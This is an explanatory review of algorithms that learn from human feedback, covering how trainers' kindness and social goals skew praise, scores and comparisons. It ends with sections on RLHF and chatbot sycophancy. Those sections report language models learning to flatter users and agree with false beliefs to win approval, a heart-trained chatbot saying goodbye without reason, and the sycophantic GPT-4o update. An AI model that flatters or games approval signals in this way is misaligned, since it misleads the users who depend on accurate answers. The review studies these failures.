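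When a person and a robot share the same goal, a robot that wrongly assumes the person is teaching provably never does better than one that wrongly assumes she isn't. The proof takes three steps and calls a robot "literal" if it assumes the person isn't teaching. First, a robot designed for a person who teaches does at least as well with her as a literal robot does. Second, a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well with it as one who doesn't. Third, a literal robot is the best match for a person who isn't teaching. The result doesn't carry over directly to trainers with social goals, who may have a goal the learner doesn't share, such as being liked.

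Milli and Dragan also used demonstrations from 60 people, some of whom were trying to teach. Even with those people, the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the robot that assumed teaching. This may be partly because the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of those who were supposed to teach. In simulations, this mixture lowered the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

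A model that predicts trainers better can be worse at revealing what they think. In an example adapted from Milli and Dragan, a trainer calls two good tables "great" and one "fine", and calls two bad tables "fine" and four "poor". Model A correctly assumes that she calls a third of bad tables "fine" and the rest "poor", while model B reverses these proportions. Both wrongly assume that good and bad tables are equally common. When she says "fine", A gives the table a 50% chance of being bad, while B gives it 67%, which is correct because B's two errors cancel out. A designer who only checked how well each model predicts her words would choose A, so it's better to also check the models' conclusions against tables of known quality.

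Correctly inferring a trainer's motive helps little if the learner doesn't act on the inference. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested six language models that received advice, some of it malicious, while carrying out tasks. The models could assess the adviser's intentions accurately but still trusted the advice too readily. The researchers tried adding a warning to the instructions, and also tried a procedure that made the model estimate the adviser's intentions and then use those estimates when choosing an action. The experiments tested advice rather than praise or criticism, but a learner that estimates a trainer's motive without using the estimate could fail in the same way.

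## What interactive learning algorithms do with socially shaped feedback

An estimate of the trainer's motive helps a learner only if its update rule, the formula that turns each piece of feedback into a change of policy, uses the estimate. TAMER, Advise, SABL and COACH, four well-known algorithms for learning from a trainer who watches and reacts, have no term for the trainer's social goals. They treat feedback meant to be kind or encouraging as information about the task, and how much harm this does depends on the update rule.

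### TAMER: predicting the trainer's score

Knox and Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. It assumes that the trainer has a fixed opinion H(s, a) of each action in each state and that her scores report it. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the learner fits a model Ĥ to the scores and then takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).

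TAMER does not add up future scores. According to *Teaching Social Behavior through Human Reinforcement for Ad hoc Teamwork* (Alkoby, Rath and Stone, 2019), a person who scores a move has already considered where it leads, so one score can stand for the long-term result. People usually react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. If the learner acts faster than that, TAMER divides each score among the learner's recent actions.

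The video-game agent that outplayed its own trainers, mentioned in the first section, used a version of TAMER with a deep neural network.

### Advise: feedback as a label

Advise, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats feedback as a label, "right" or "wrong", that is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

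C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.9, two "right" labels raise the learner's probability that an action is right to almost 99%, as two praises did in the example of the dog at the fork. Opposite labels cancel, so eleven "right" and nine "wrong" labels have the same effect as two "right" labels alone. Silence does not change the probability.

In tests with artificial feedback, Advise did better than other methods because it accounted for inconsistent trainers. Cederborg and colleagues then tested it with people in the Pac-Man study described earlier.

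### SABL: silence as feedback

Trainers often give no feedback, and its absence can be informative. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), which makes use of this information, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account.

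SABL assumes that the trainer first decides whether an action was right, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise criticises it. This gives each response the following probability:

| Response | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
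|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Criticism | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

After each response, the learner multiplies its belief in each possible target action by the matching entry, rescales the beliefs to sum to 1, and takes the most probable action next time.

Suppose a trainer never misjudges an action, and stays silent after 10% of right actions and 80% of wrong ones. Silence is then eight times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. If a learner with four equally likely options tries one and hears nothing, the probability that it chose correctly drops from 25% to 4%. If the trainer misjudges one action in ten, the ratio falls from 8 to about 4.3, because she is sometimes silent after right actions that she mistook for wrong ones.

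A learner rarely knows μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, so a second version, I-SABL, infers them along with the target policy, much as the learner in the previous section inferred a trainer's motive along with the task value. Once praise and criticism have shown which actions are right in some situations, the learner can check how often the trainer stayed silent in those situations.

Loftin and colleagues tested both versions with people who trained a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points, and the dog had to run in the correct one of four directions. In the first study, SABL learned all twelve responses in 53% of sessions. The figure was 17% for a learner modelled on TAMER, which averaged praise (+1) and criticism (−1), and 19% for one modelled on Cobot, which also counted silence as 0.

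The researchers had set μ₊ equal to μ₋, which makes silence uninformative, so SABL's advantage there could not have come from how it interpreted silence. It may have come partly from how SABL handled corrections. SABL used only the last response to each action, so a trainer who pressed the wrong button could undo the mistake at once, whereas the other two learners added up all her responses.

The second study did test learning from silence. I-SABL learned all twelve responses in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence. Both studies were small, and many participants did not finish training even one dog. In the first study, 71 of the 126 people who started trained at least one, as did 26 of 43 in the second.

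Simulations show how much a wrong assumption about silence can slow learning. The table gives the average number of steps an artificial learner needed to identify the right policy for crossing a grid out of 192 candidates.

| What the learner assumes about silence | Trainer mostly praises | Trainer mostly criticises |
|---|---|---|
| It means nothing | 153 | 191 |
| It means "wrong" | 65 | Failed in most runs |
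| It means "right" | Failed in most runs | 51 |
| Nothing at first, then infers the meaning (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |

I-SABL gets nearly as much information from a trainer who praises good work and says nothing about the rest as from one who criticises openly. This is encouraging for socially shaped feedback because trainers may withhold criticism, just as many people who noticed a smudge on a stranger's face said nothing about it.

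### COACH: feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for the policy-dependent feedback they had found in their dog experiment. COACH does not estimate what the trainer thinks of each action. It changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s).

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, and ∇π(a | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by π(a | s) keeps common actions from becoming more likely merely because they receive feedback more often. If feedback equals advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

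The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that used its camera images to choose a movement every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that the trainer had built up from parts. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew what feedback COACH expects, so the comparison is weak evidence of how either algorithm would do with an ordinary user.

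TAMER can also lose a behavior it has learned, even when the trainer rewards that behavior. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to drive forward when a cylinder was in view. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot then drove forward. TAMER had learned to predict a larger reward for staying still, so the single reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. COACH avoids this problem because any positive feedback strengthens the action. A trainer who praises a learner lavishly at first and mildly once it is competent could cause the same loss in TAMER.

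### A point added to every score

The update rules are simple enough that one can work out by hand how a trainer's social goals would affect the updates. The calculations below apply the formulas to invented numbers and are not published results.

Suppose that, out of kindness, the owner of the table-laying robot adds the same bonus to every score. In TAMER, every prediction rises by that amount, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change.

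This holds only for actions the robot has tried. In the learner that Loftin and colleagues modelled on TAMER, an untried action has a predicted score of 0. If the owner thinks a glass at the table's edge deserves −1 and a glass behind the plate +1, a robot that tries the edge first will try behind the plate next, because 0 is better than −1. If she adds 2 points to each score, the edge gets +1, which is better than 0, so the robot keeps choosing the edge and never learns that behind the plate would get +3.

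In COACH, the bonus leaves the average update unchanged. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so a bonus for all of them cancels out. MacGlashan and colleagues' formula allows for this, since it accepts any offset that does not depend on the action. But the individual updates vary more. Take the glass example from the first section, in which a beginner chooses each placement half the time and the advantages are +2 and −2. Let θ be the log odds of the good placement and α be 1:

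| Placement | Honest feedback | Change in θ | With a bonus of 3 | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the plate | +2 | +1.0 | +5 | +2.5 |
| At the edge | −2 | +1.0 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0 | +1.0 | +3 | +1.0 |

Every attempt improves the policy when the feedback is honest, but with the bonus, each glass placed at the edge makes the policy slightly worse, and improvements from good placements have to offset this.

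That takes longer if good attempts are rare. A robot that places the glass well one time in ten has about a 35% chance of never doing so in its first ten attempts, and in that case the bonus would teach it over those attempts to prefer the edge. The average update is still correct, but a person who trains a robot for five minutes sees too few attempts for the updates to average out.

Advise and SABL have no scale to add a bonus to. It affects them only if it turns criticism into silence or praise.

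A learner that plans ahead is much more vulnerable than TAMER to a constant bonus at every step. With a discount factor of γ, a bonus of *b* per step is worth b / (1 − γ) to a learner that never finishes. If γ is 0.99, a tenth of a point per step is worth 10 points, so the learner would put off finishing a task unless finishing earned more than 10 points. Standing still would also earn the bonus, so the learner would not need the reward cycles described earlier. About 70% of the messages in Sophie's Kitchen were positive, so a surplus of praise is a realistic problem.

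TAMER avoids positive reward cycles by ignoring future feedback. Knox and Stone later built a version that plans ahead using predictions of the trainer's feedback. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, this version requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the point at which a task ends.

### A smaller gap between good and bad

Kind trainers usually raise their scores for bad work more than for good work, as the students who wanted harmony in their project groups did. Suppose this halves the gap between the two placements' average scores and leaves the random error in each score unchanged. The robot then needs about four times as many scores to tell the placements apart, because halving the error of an average takes four times as many scores.

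Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. To have a 95% chance of ranking the placements correctly, TAMER needs 6 scores per placement if they really differ by 2 points, and 22 if they seem to differ by 1 point.

The same factor applies to COACH. Halving the gap halves the average step towards the better placement but doesn't shrink the random part of each step. A designer can double α to restore the average step, but that also doubles the random part.

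The robot needs fewer extra scores if kindness also makes scores steadier, as it may have done in the computer experiments of the 1990s, where the polite group's ratings varied less. If the gap and the random error both halve, the robot needs no extra scores.

For Advise, a smaller gap means less reliable labels. If a trainer who used to praise 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones now praises 70% and 30%, each label provides about a fifth as much evidence. A learner that still assumes C = 0.9 will also be overconfident, because after two "right" labels it will be almost 99% sure when it should be about 84% sure.

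### Praise for bad work

The kind trainer in the previous section praised 95% of good work and 80% of bad work. Her mistakes nearly all go one way, while Advise assumes that she mislabels good and bad actions equally often. Suppose she judges 20 glasses in each position and her labels match these rates exactly:

| | Behind the plate | At the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Her labels | 19 praise, 1 criticism | 16 praise, 4 criticism |
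| Average label (+1 or −1) | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Probability of "right", Advise with C = 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Probability of "right", Advise with C = 0.575 | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Probability of "right", separate error rates for good and bad work | 87% | 6% |

Advise classifies both placements as right. Lowering C to 0.575, the trainer's true accuracy if half of the glasses are well placed, hardly helps, because at any C above 0.5, receiving more praise than criticism counts in an action's favour. SABL has the same weakness because it uses a single error rate, ε, for both mistaken praise and mistaken criticism.

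The last row uses her actual habits. She praises a right action with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.80, while her criticism is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so one criticism outweighs eight praises. A designer could add these two rates to Advise's formula with a small change, but would first have to estimate them, for example from her feedback on tables that the robot knows are bad.

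TAMER and COACH do better here, although they use less information about the trainer. Both depend on how the average feedback for one placement compares with that for the other, and +0.9 is still higher than +0.6. Her kindness is another case of a smaller gap between the averages, but this gap is very small. A candid trainer who praises 90% of good work and 10% of bad work would produce averages of +0.8 and −0.8. A learner would need roughly 30 times as many labels from the kind trainer to rank the placements with the same confidence.

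All four algorithms learn the wrong thing if bad work gets more praise than good work, as when an owner prefers a worse table because a child helped with it.

He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, relaxed the assumption that people praise only the best action. In their model, the probability of praise falls off with the distance between the learner's action and the one the trainer has in mind:

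P(praise) = μ₊ · exp(−distance² / 2σ²).

The learner estimates σ, which measures how far off an action can be and still earn praise. If μ₊, the probability of praise for the best action, is 0.9 and σ is 1, a trainer praises the best action 90% of the time, an action one step away 55% of the time, and an action two steps away 12% of the time. Criticism becomes more likely as actions get further from the best one. According to He and colleagues, their method outperformed I-SABL in tests that included 40 people training a virtual dog.

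Their model fits the partial credit that people gave the card-playing robot for near misses, but not an owner who is kindest about the worst failures, because it assumes that praise always declines as an action gets further from the desired one. It also needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for positions of a glass but much harder for ways of greeting a guest.

### Who stays silent, and why

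Loftin and colleagues also used the SABL model to classify trainers. They called a session balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones, reward-focused if she responded to most right actions but few wrong ones, and punishment-focused if she responded to most wrong actions but few right ones.

Among volunteers, 125 sessions were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 mostly silent. The researchers recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training forums, where training with treats alone is common. In the first study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. Among people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, more than 80% of sessions were balanced. A designer who tested a learner on only one of these groups would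 be misled about what silence means.

A reward-focused trainer may be following a teaching method, or she may dislike punishing. To test whether sympathy plays a part, the researchers changed what the learner looked like, expecting people to punish a dog less than a robot, a snake or an arrow. The share of reward-focused sessions differed little, at 14% for the dog, 10% for the robot, 9% for the snake and 12% for the arrow.

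In another variation, the dog cried audibly when trainers punished it. Trainers could earn a bonus if the dog learned at least 90% of its responses, and the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

| Dog | Bonus | Sessions | Reward-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | $0.25 | 178 | 14% |
| Cries | $0.25 | 25 | 24% |
| Silent | $0.75 | 52 | 10% |
| Cries | $0.75 | 46 | 24% |

Both comparisons suggest sympathy, but Loftin and colleagues' tests found no significant differences. Combining the rows gives 17 of 71 sessions with the crying dog and 30 of 230 with the silent one. That difference would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03) if every session came from a different person, but some people trained several dogs. The researchers also could not check whether people had their speakers on.

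Designers need to know whether the crying dog learned worse, but the paper does not report what the dogs learned in each condition. It also excludes online sessions in which the dog learned less than half of its responses, so it would have missed cases where sympathy ruined the training. The Facebook experiment described earlier varied a social goal and measured how well the agents played, but the goal was competition, which gave trainers a reason to be accurate. None of these experiments tests kindness or encouragement in this way. A direct test would ask some trainers to be accurate and others to be encouraging, give them all the same learner, and compare the resulting policies.

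### When the meaning of silence changes

SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer keeps the same strategy throughout, and most trainers do. In the first volunteer study, 85% of sessions had the same strategy in both halves. The most common change was from reward-focused to balanced, which happened in 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused. *Learning Something from Nothing* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues) reports that this change often coincided with better performance by the dog, and suggests that trainers were trying to preserve a habit the dog had already learned.

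Some trainers described gradually changing how they gave feedback. One ignored mistakes at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them once it had learned. Another rewarded every correct response early on and only some of them later. In both cases, silence at first indicates a mistake, but later indicates nothing in particular, or even a correct response.

A learner can lose a skill if it misses a change in how its trainer gives feedback. Suppose a robot is choosing between two placements, with ε at 0.1, and has correctly inferred that silence is 4.3 times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one. The owner praises the good placement three times, which makes the odds 729 to 1 in its favour. She then stops responding because she is satisfied. After five silences the odds have fallen to about 1 to 2, and the robot switches to the bad placement, at the table's edge.

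The robot could get the owner to give feedback again by making a mistake. Loftin and colleagues cite a study by Knox and others (2012) in which people gave less feedback over time but gave more when the learner made mistakes. A robot that occasionally made a deliberate mistake to test what silence meant would avoid the sudden loss, though it would misplace a few glasses. The study also suggests that fatigue is not the only reason feedback tapers.

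### A separate button for social conduct

Designers can let trainers give feedback on effectiveness and social acceptability separately. In STAR (Socially Training Agents via Reinforcement), a framework by Alkoby and colleagues, the trainer has one set of buttons for how effective an action was and another for whether it was socially acceptable. The learner builds a separate model of each judgement. It then picks the action with the highest predicted effectiveness among those it predicts are socially acceptable.

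The order of these steps matters. Suppose the robot's quickest route to the table means pushing a child aside and has a predicted effectiveness of 5, while a detour has 1. If the designer subtracts 3 points for bad conduct, pushing still scores higher, 2 to 1. Under STAR, the robot takes the detour however much more effective pushing is predicted to be.

The researchers tested STAR on a version of the video game Tetris in which two artificial players took turns placing coloured blocks. Both wanted to clear rows, but each also liked some colours next to each other and disliked others. Under one social code, a move was unacceptable if it harmed the pair's combined preferences. Under a stricter code, it was unacceptable if it harmed the other player at all. The experiment compared four designs over ten games:

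| Feedback that reached the learners | Rows cleared | Acceptable moves |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness only | Most | Few |
| Social conduct only | Fewest | Most |
| Both, blended into one signal | Nearly as many as effectiveness only | Few |
| Both, kept separate | Close to the limit for acceptable play by the last three games | Rose with practice |

The third row is the most relevant to ordinary scores. Learners trained on feedback that blended the two judgements learned almost nothing about social conduct, although the feedback contained all the necessary information. An effective but unacceptable move could receive both positive and negative feedback, and the learners could not tell which judgement each reflected. The owner who gives a faultless table a 1 because the robot pushed a child creates the same confusion.

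The feedback in these games came from a program that followed a policy taught by a person, not from live trainers. The experiment therefore shows what the learners can do with two clean signals, but does not test whether people would keep the signals apart. STAR also treats every action as either acceptable or unacceptable, and assumes that everyone on the team agrees and that at least one acceptable action is always available. If a trainer is too polite to press the button for unacceptable conduct, the learner will treat her silence as a sign that the action is acceptable or learn nothing from it, depending on how the designer records it.

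People may also prefer to tell a learner what to do instead of scoring what it did. *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, by Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, cites experiments by Chi and Malle in which most people who taught an agent to behave properly in a medical setting gave both instructions and scores. The paper's algorithm accepts both. An instruction makes the named action more likely, and a score makes the learner's last action more or less likely in proportion to the score's size.

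In simulations, the learner had to cross a grid to a goal without entering forbidden rooms. More instruction made it enter those rooms less often, and more evaluation helped it reach the goal. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation gave the best compromise. The artificial trainers chose between instruction and evaluation at random, but a person with a social goal might not. A robot owner who finds criticism awkward could give an instruction whenever the robot does badly and a score only when it does well. The robot's scores would then look excellent, but the instructions would still show it what to change.

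### Separating tone from content

Spoken or written feedback can be split after the trainer has given it. In Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, the learner divides each message into its sentiment ζ, which is how positive or negative it sounds, and the features **f** that it is about. It then looks for weights **w**, the value the trainer puts on each feature, that explain the sentiment:

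ζ = **f** · **w** + random error.

The type of message determines what it refers to. "Good job" refers to everything the learner just did, "top left would have been better" refers to the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" refers only to yellow objects.

In the first part of the study, 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and sent messages afterwards. Evaluative messages appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of features in 34% and instructions in 6%. Trainers mostly began with descriptions and moved to praise as their partners improved, so here too the feedback changed with the learner's progress.

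Another 148 people then trained one of three artificial learners. The score is the percentage of the highest possible result, averaged over ten rounds.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Takes messages literally | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0 |
| Also draws conclusions from what the trainer leaves out | 42.8 |
| Human learners in the earlier games | 44.3 |

The human learners had an advantage because they could see their score after each round. The third learner adds two assumptions. If a trainer names a feature without sentiment ("pink circles"), she probably likes it, and if she does not mention a feature, it is probably not worth collecting. The second assumption works like I-SABL's treatment of silence and would suit a kind trainer who mentions only what she likes.

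Splitting a message shows what the trainer is talking about but not why she is saying it. Suppose a robot collects three pink objects and two yellow ones, and the trainer writes "Great try! Yellow is bad." She may have written "Great try!" only to soften the criticism, but the literal learner interprets each sentence separately and treats the first as praise for the whole collection. If the sentences have sentiments of +15 and −16 on the paper's scale, the learner gives yellow a value of about −15 from the second sentence. It can then account for the first only by giving pink a very high value. With the paper's settings, that value is about +33, although no object in the game was worth more than 10.

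A learner could avoid this by giving less weight to praise that comes with a criticism, or by using only the descriptive messages, since a message like "yellow is bad" is not about the robot's ability and gives trainers less to soften. In a further test that used one type of message at a time, the third learner scored 58.2 with descriptions and 50.4 with evaluations. Trainers' politeness can still affect what a learner gets from descriptions. The neural network misinterpreted negative descriptions, which trainers had rarely written in the games it learned from.

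## Ratings and comparisons used to train language models

People who train chatbots usually pick the better of two answers or tap a thumbs-up. They seldom write messages that a developer could split into tone and content, and the developer pools the judgements of many trainers. A language model first learns to predict text (pre-training) and then to imitate good answers to sample requests (supervised fine-tuning). The trainers' judgements are used in the next stage, preference training, which is often done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the developer fits a reward model to the judgements, then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

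Anything that influences trainers' ratings and comparisons can also influence the chatbot trained on them. Much of the research concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy.

### Which social goals cancel in a comparison

Developers usually fit reward models to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(x, y) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, the probability that a trainer prefers *y* to *y′* is

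P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the Boltzmann formula from the first section with two options and β set to 1. The developer adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the trainers' choices, which means minimising the average of −ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). If trainers prefer one answer to another in 62 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(62/38), or about 0.5.

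Because only differences in reward matter, some social goals cancel and others don't. Suppose two answers have task values of 1.0 and 0.5:

| What the trainer adds | Better answer | Worse answer | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.8 to both, out of kindness to the chatbot | 1.8 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 0.3 to the worse answer, out of sympathy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 0.8 to the worse answer, for its warm tone | 1.0 | 1.3 | 43% |

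When a trainer compares two answers, being equally kind to both doesn't affect the comparison. Neither does judging them against what the chatbot usually manages, because she subtracts the same amount from both. Such policy-dependent feedback causes errors in some simpler algorithms but does no harm here.

Only one answer earns the bonus for a warm tone, so the bonus doesn't cancel out when the two answers are compared. The reward model learns to score the worse answer 0.3 higher.

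### Annotators and users

Paid annotators supply most comparisons of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these annotators, who follow the developer's guidelines, with users, who have their own goals. Annotators judge text for an employer and have little reason to be kind to the chatbot, but they may still be considerate of the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that annotators may favour an answer that lets the user save face, even when they don't share the user's belief.

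Users rate a chatbot they are talking to, usually in its own app, so politeness could affect their ratings, and a few users may rate strategically. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone towards the AI as blunt in 81.5% of conversations, polite in 5.6% and deferential in 0.4%. But few users rate anything. In the chatbot that Han and colleagues studied, about one message in a thousand received a heart. If polite users leave more hearts than blunt ones, they could supply much of the data despite being a small minority. Neither study measured whether polite users leave more hearts.

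A rating can be too high for two reasons. The trainer may give a thumbs-up to be kind, for instance to thank the chatbot for trying. Or the chatbot may flatter the trainer, who then sincerely thinks its answer was good. The trainer is acting on a social goal only in the first case, but the developer receives the same thumbs-up in both.

A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so developers train a classifier to predict how likely an answer is to receive one, and use the prediction as a reward. Differences in raters' kindness between conversations then become a problem, because kindness does not cancel out as it can when a rater compares two answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of chatbots for live use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could predict ratings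 by recognising the type of conversation, without learning which answers were good.

### How optimisation finds the manner that earns goodwill

In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the language model after training follows

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(η · r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the model before preference training and η is how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose π₀ writes the warm but worse answer from the example one time in ten, and the better answer otherwise. The reward model prefers the warm one by 0.3:

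| Strength of optimisation, η | Share of warm but worse answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 98% |

Trainers preferred the warm answer only 57% of the time, yet under strong optimisation the chatbot almost always gives it. Training makes warm answers more common as long as the chatbot occasionally writes one, even if nobody tells it that warmth earns goodwill.

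A developer can get a similar result without further training by drawing several answers and returning the one with the highest reward. If each answer has a 10% chance of being warm, the chance that at least one is warm is 34% with four draws (1 − 0.9⁴) and 81% with 16.

Shapira and colleagues derive a general condition for answers that vary in reward. Agreement with a user's false belief becomes more common if and only if the average of exp(ηr) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, where r is the reward and η is the strength of optimisation. This average gives extra weight to rare high scores. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections have the higher average reward (0.5 against 0.3), and at η = 0.1 agreement becomes slightly rarer. At η = 1 it becomes more common, so a developer who tested only weak optimisation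 would miss the problem.

The researchers also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a language model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. This is evidence about chatbots that flatter users, but it doesn't show whether the people whose feedback trained the reward models were being kind, shared the mistakes or overlooked them.

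### Training a chatbot to collect hearts

Han and colleagues at Meta tried optimising for users' goodwill directly. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a message to give it a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict which answers would get one. They combined it with two reward models fitted to annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). Then they trained three versions of a language model that differed only in the weight on hearts, and randomly assigned users to them.

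| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

(The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages.)

The versions trained for hearts sounded more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The one with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn.

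The goodbyes came from the training data, in which users often left a heart as they finished a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The user may have meant the heart for the whole conversation, but the reward model credited the farewell, much as Sophie's algorithm credited her last action with praise meant for something else. Of the chatbot-rating studies here, this one comes closest to showing that users were being kind to the chatbot. But nobody asked users why they left hearts, and some surely just enjoyed the encouragement. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model for hearts was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

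*CharacterFlywheel* describes the same habit of rating at the end of a conversation, along with thanks and good wishes. Users also tended to rate the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so the reward model scored long answers above useful questions. The developers judged these reward models unsuitable for direct optimisation and used them only to provide extra scores for ranking candidate answers.

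### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and it changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

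OpenAI's first explanation of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

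A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 1 point above a flattering one on the primary signal but 2 points below it on user ratings. With weights of 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.2 on user ratings, the candid answer's combined score is higher by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is lower by 0.2, although the scores on each signal are unchanged.

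OpenAI's checks before releasing the update did not include a specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the chatbot's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because a trial with a small number of users went well. Such a trial is a weak safeguard against sycophancy because it measures the same approval that the chatbot had learned to win.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that signal caused. The episode shows that the chatbot flattered its users, but it is unknown whether users were also being kind to the chatbot.

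### What users' approval measures

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one language model that differed in their instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, two were told to be sycophantic, one softly and one strongly, and a baseline had no special instructions. They first measured how often each version answered correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions and rated it on five-point scales.

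| Version | Correct after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Softly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People liked the most accurate version of the chatbot least. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline, which already agreed with users a good deal. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and the quality of their final drafts did not clearly differ between chatbot versions.

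The accuracy test and the discussions were separate, so participants did not choose wrong answers over right ones. The instructions also changed both tone and agreement, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the objective version's tone or its level of agreement.

Experiments have also found that people approve of chatbots that flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely than the other participants to report that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave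 the most useful advice. Their choices would therefore not give a developer a measure of good advice.

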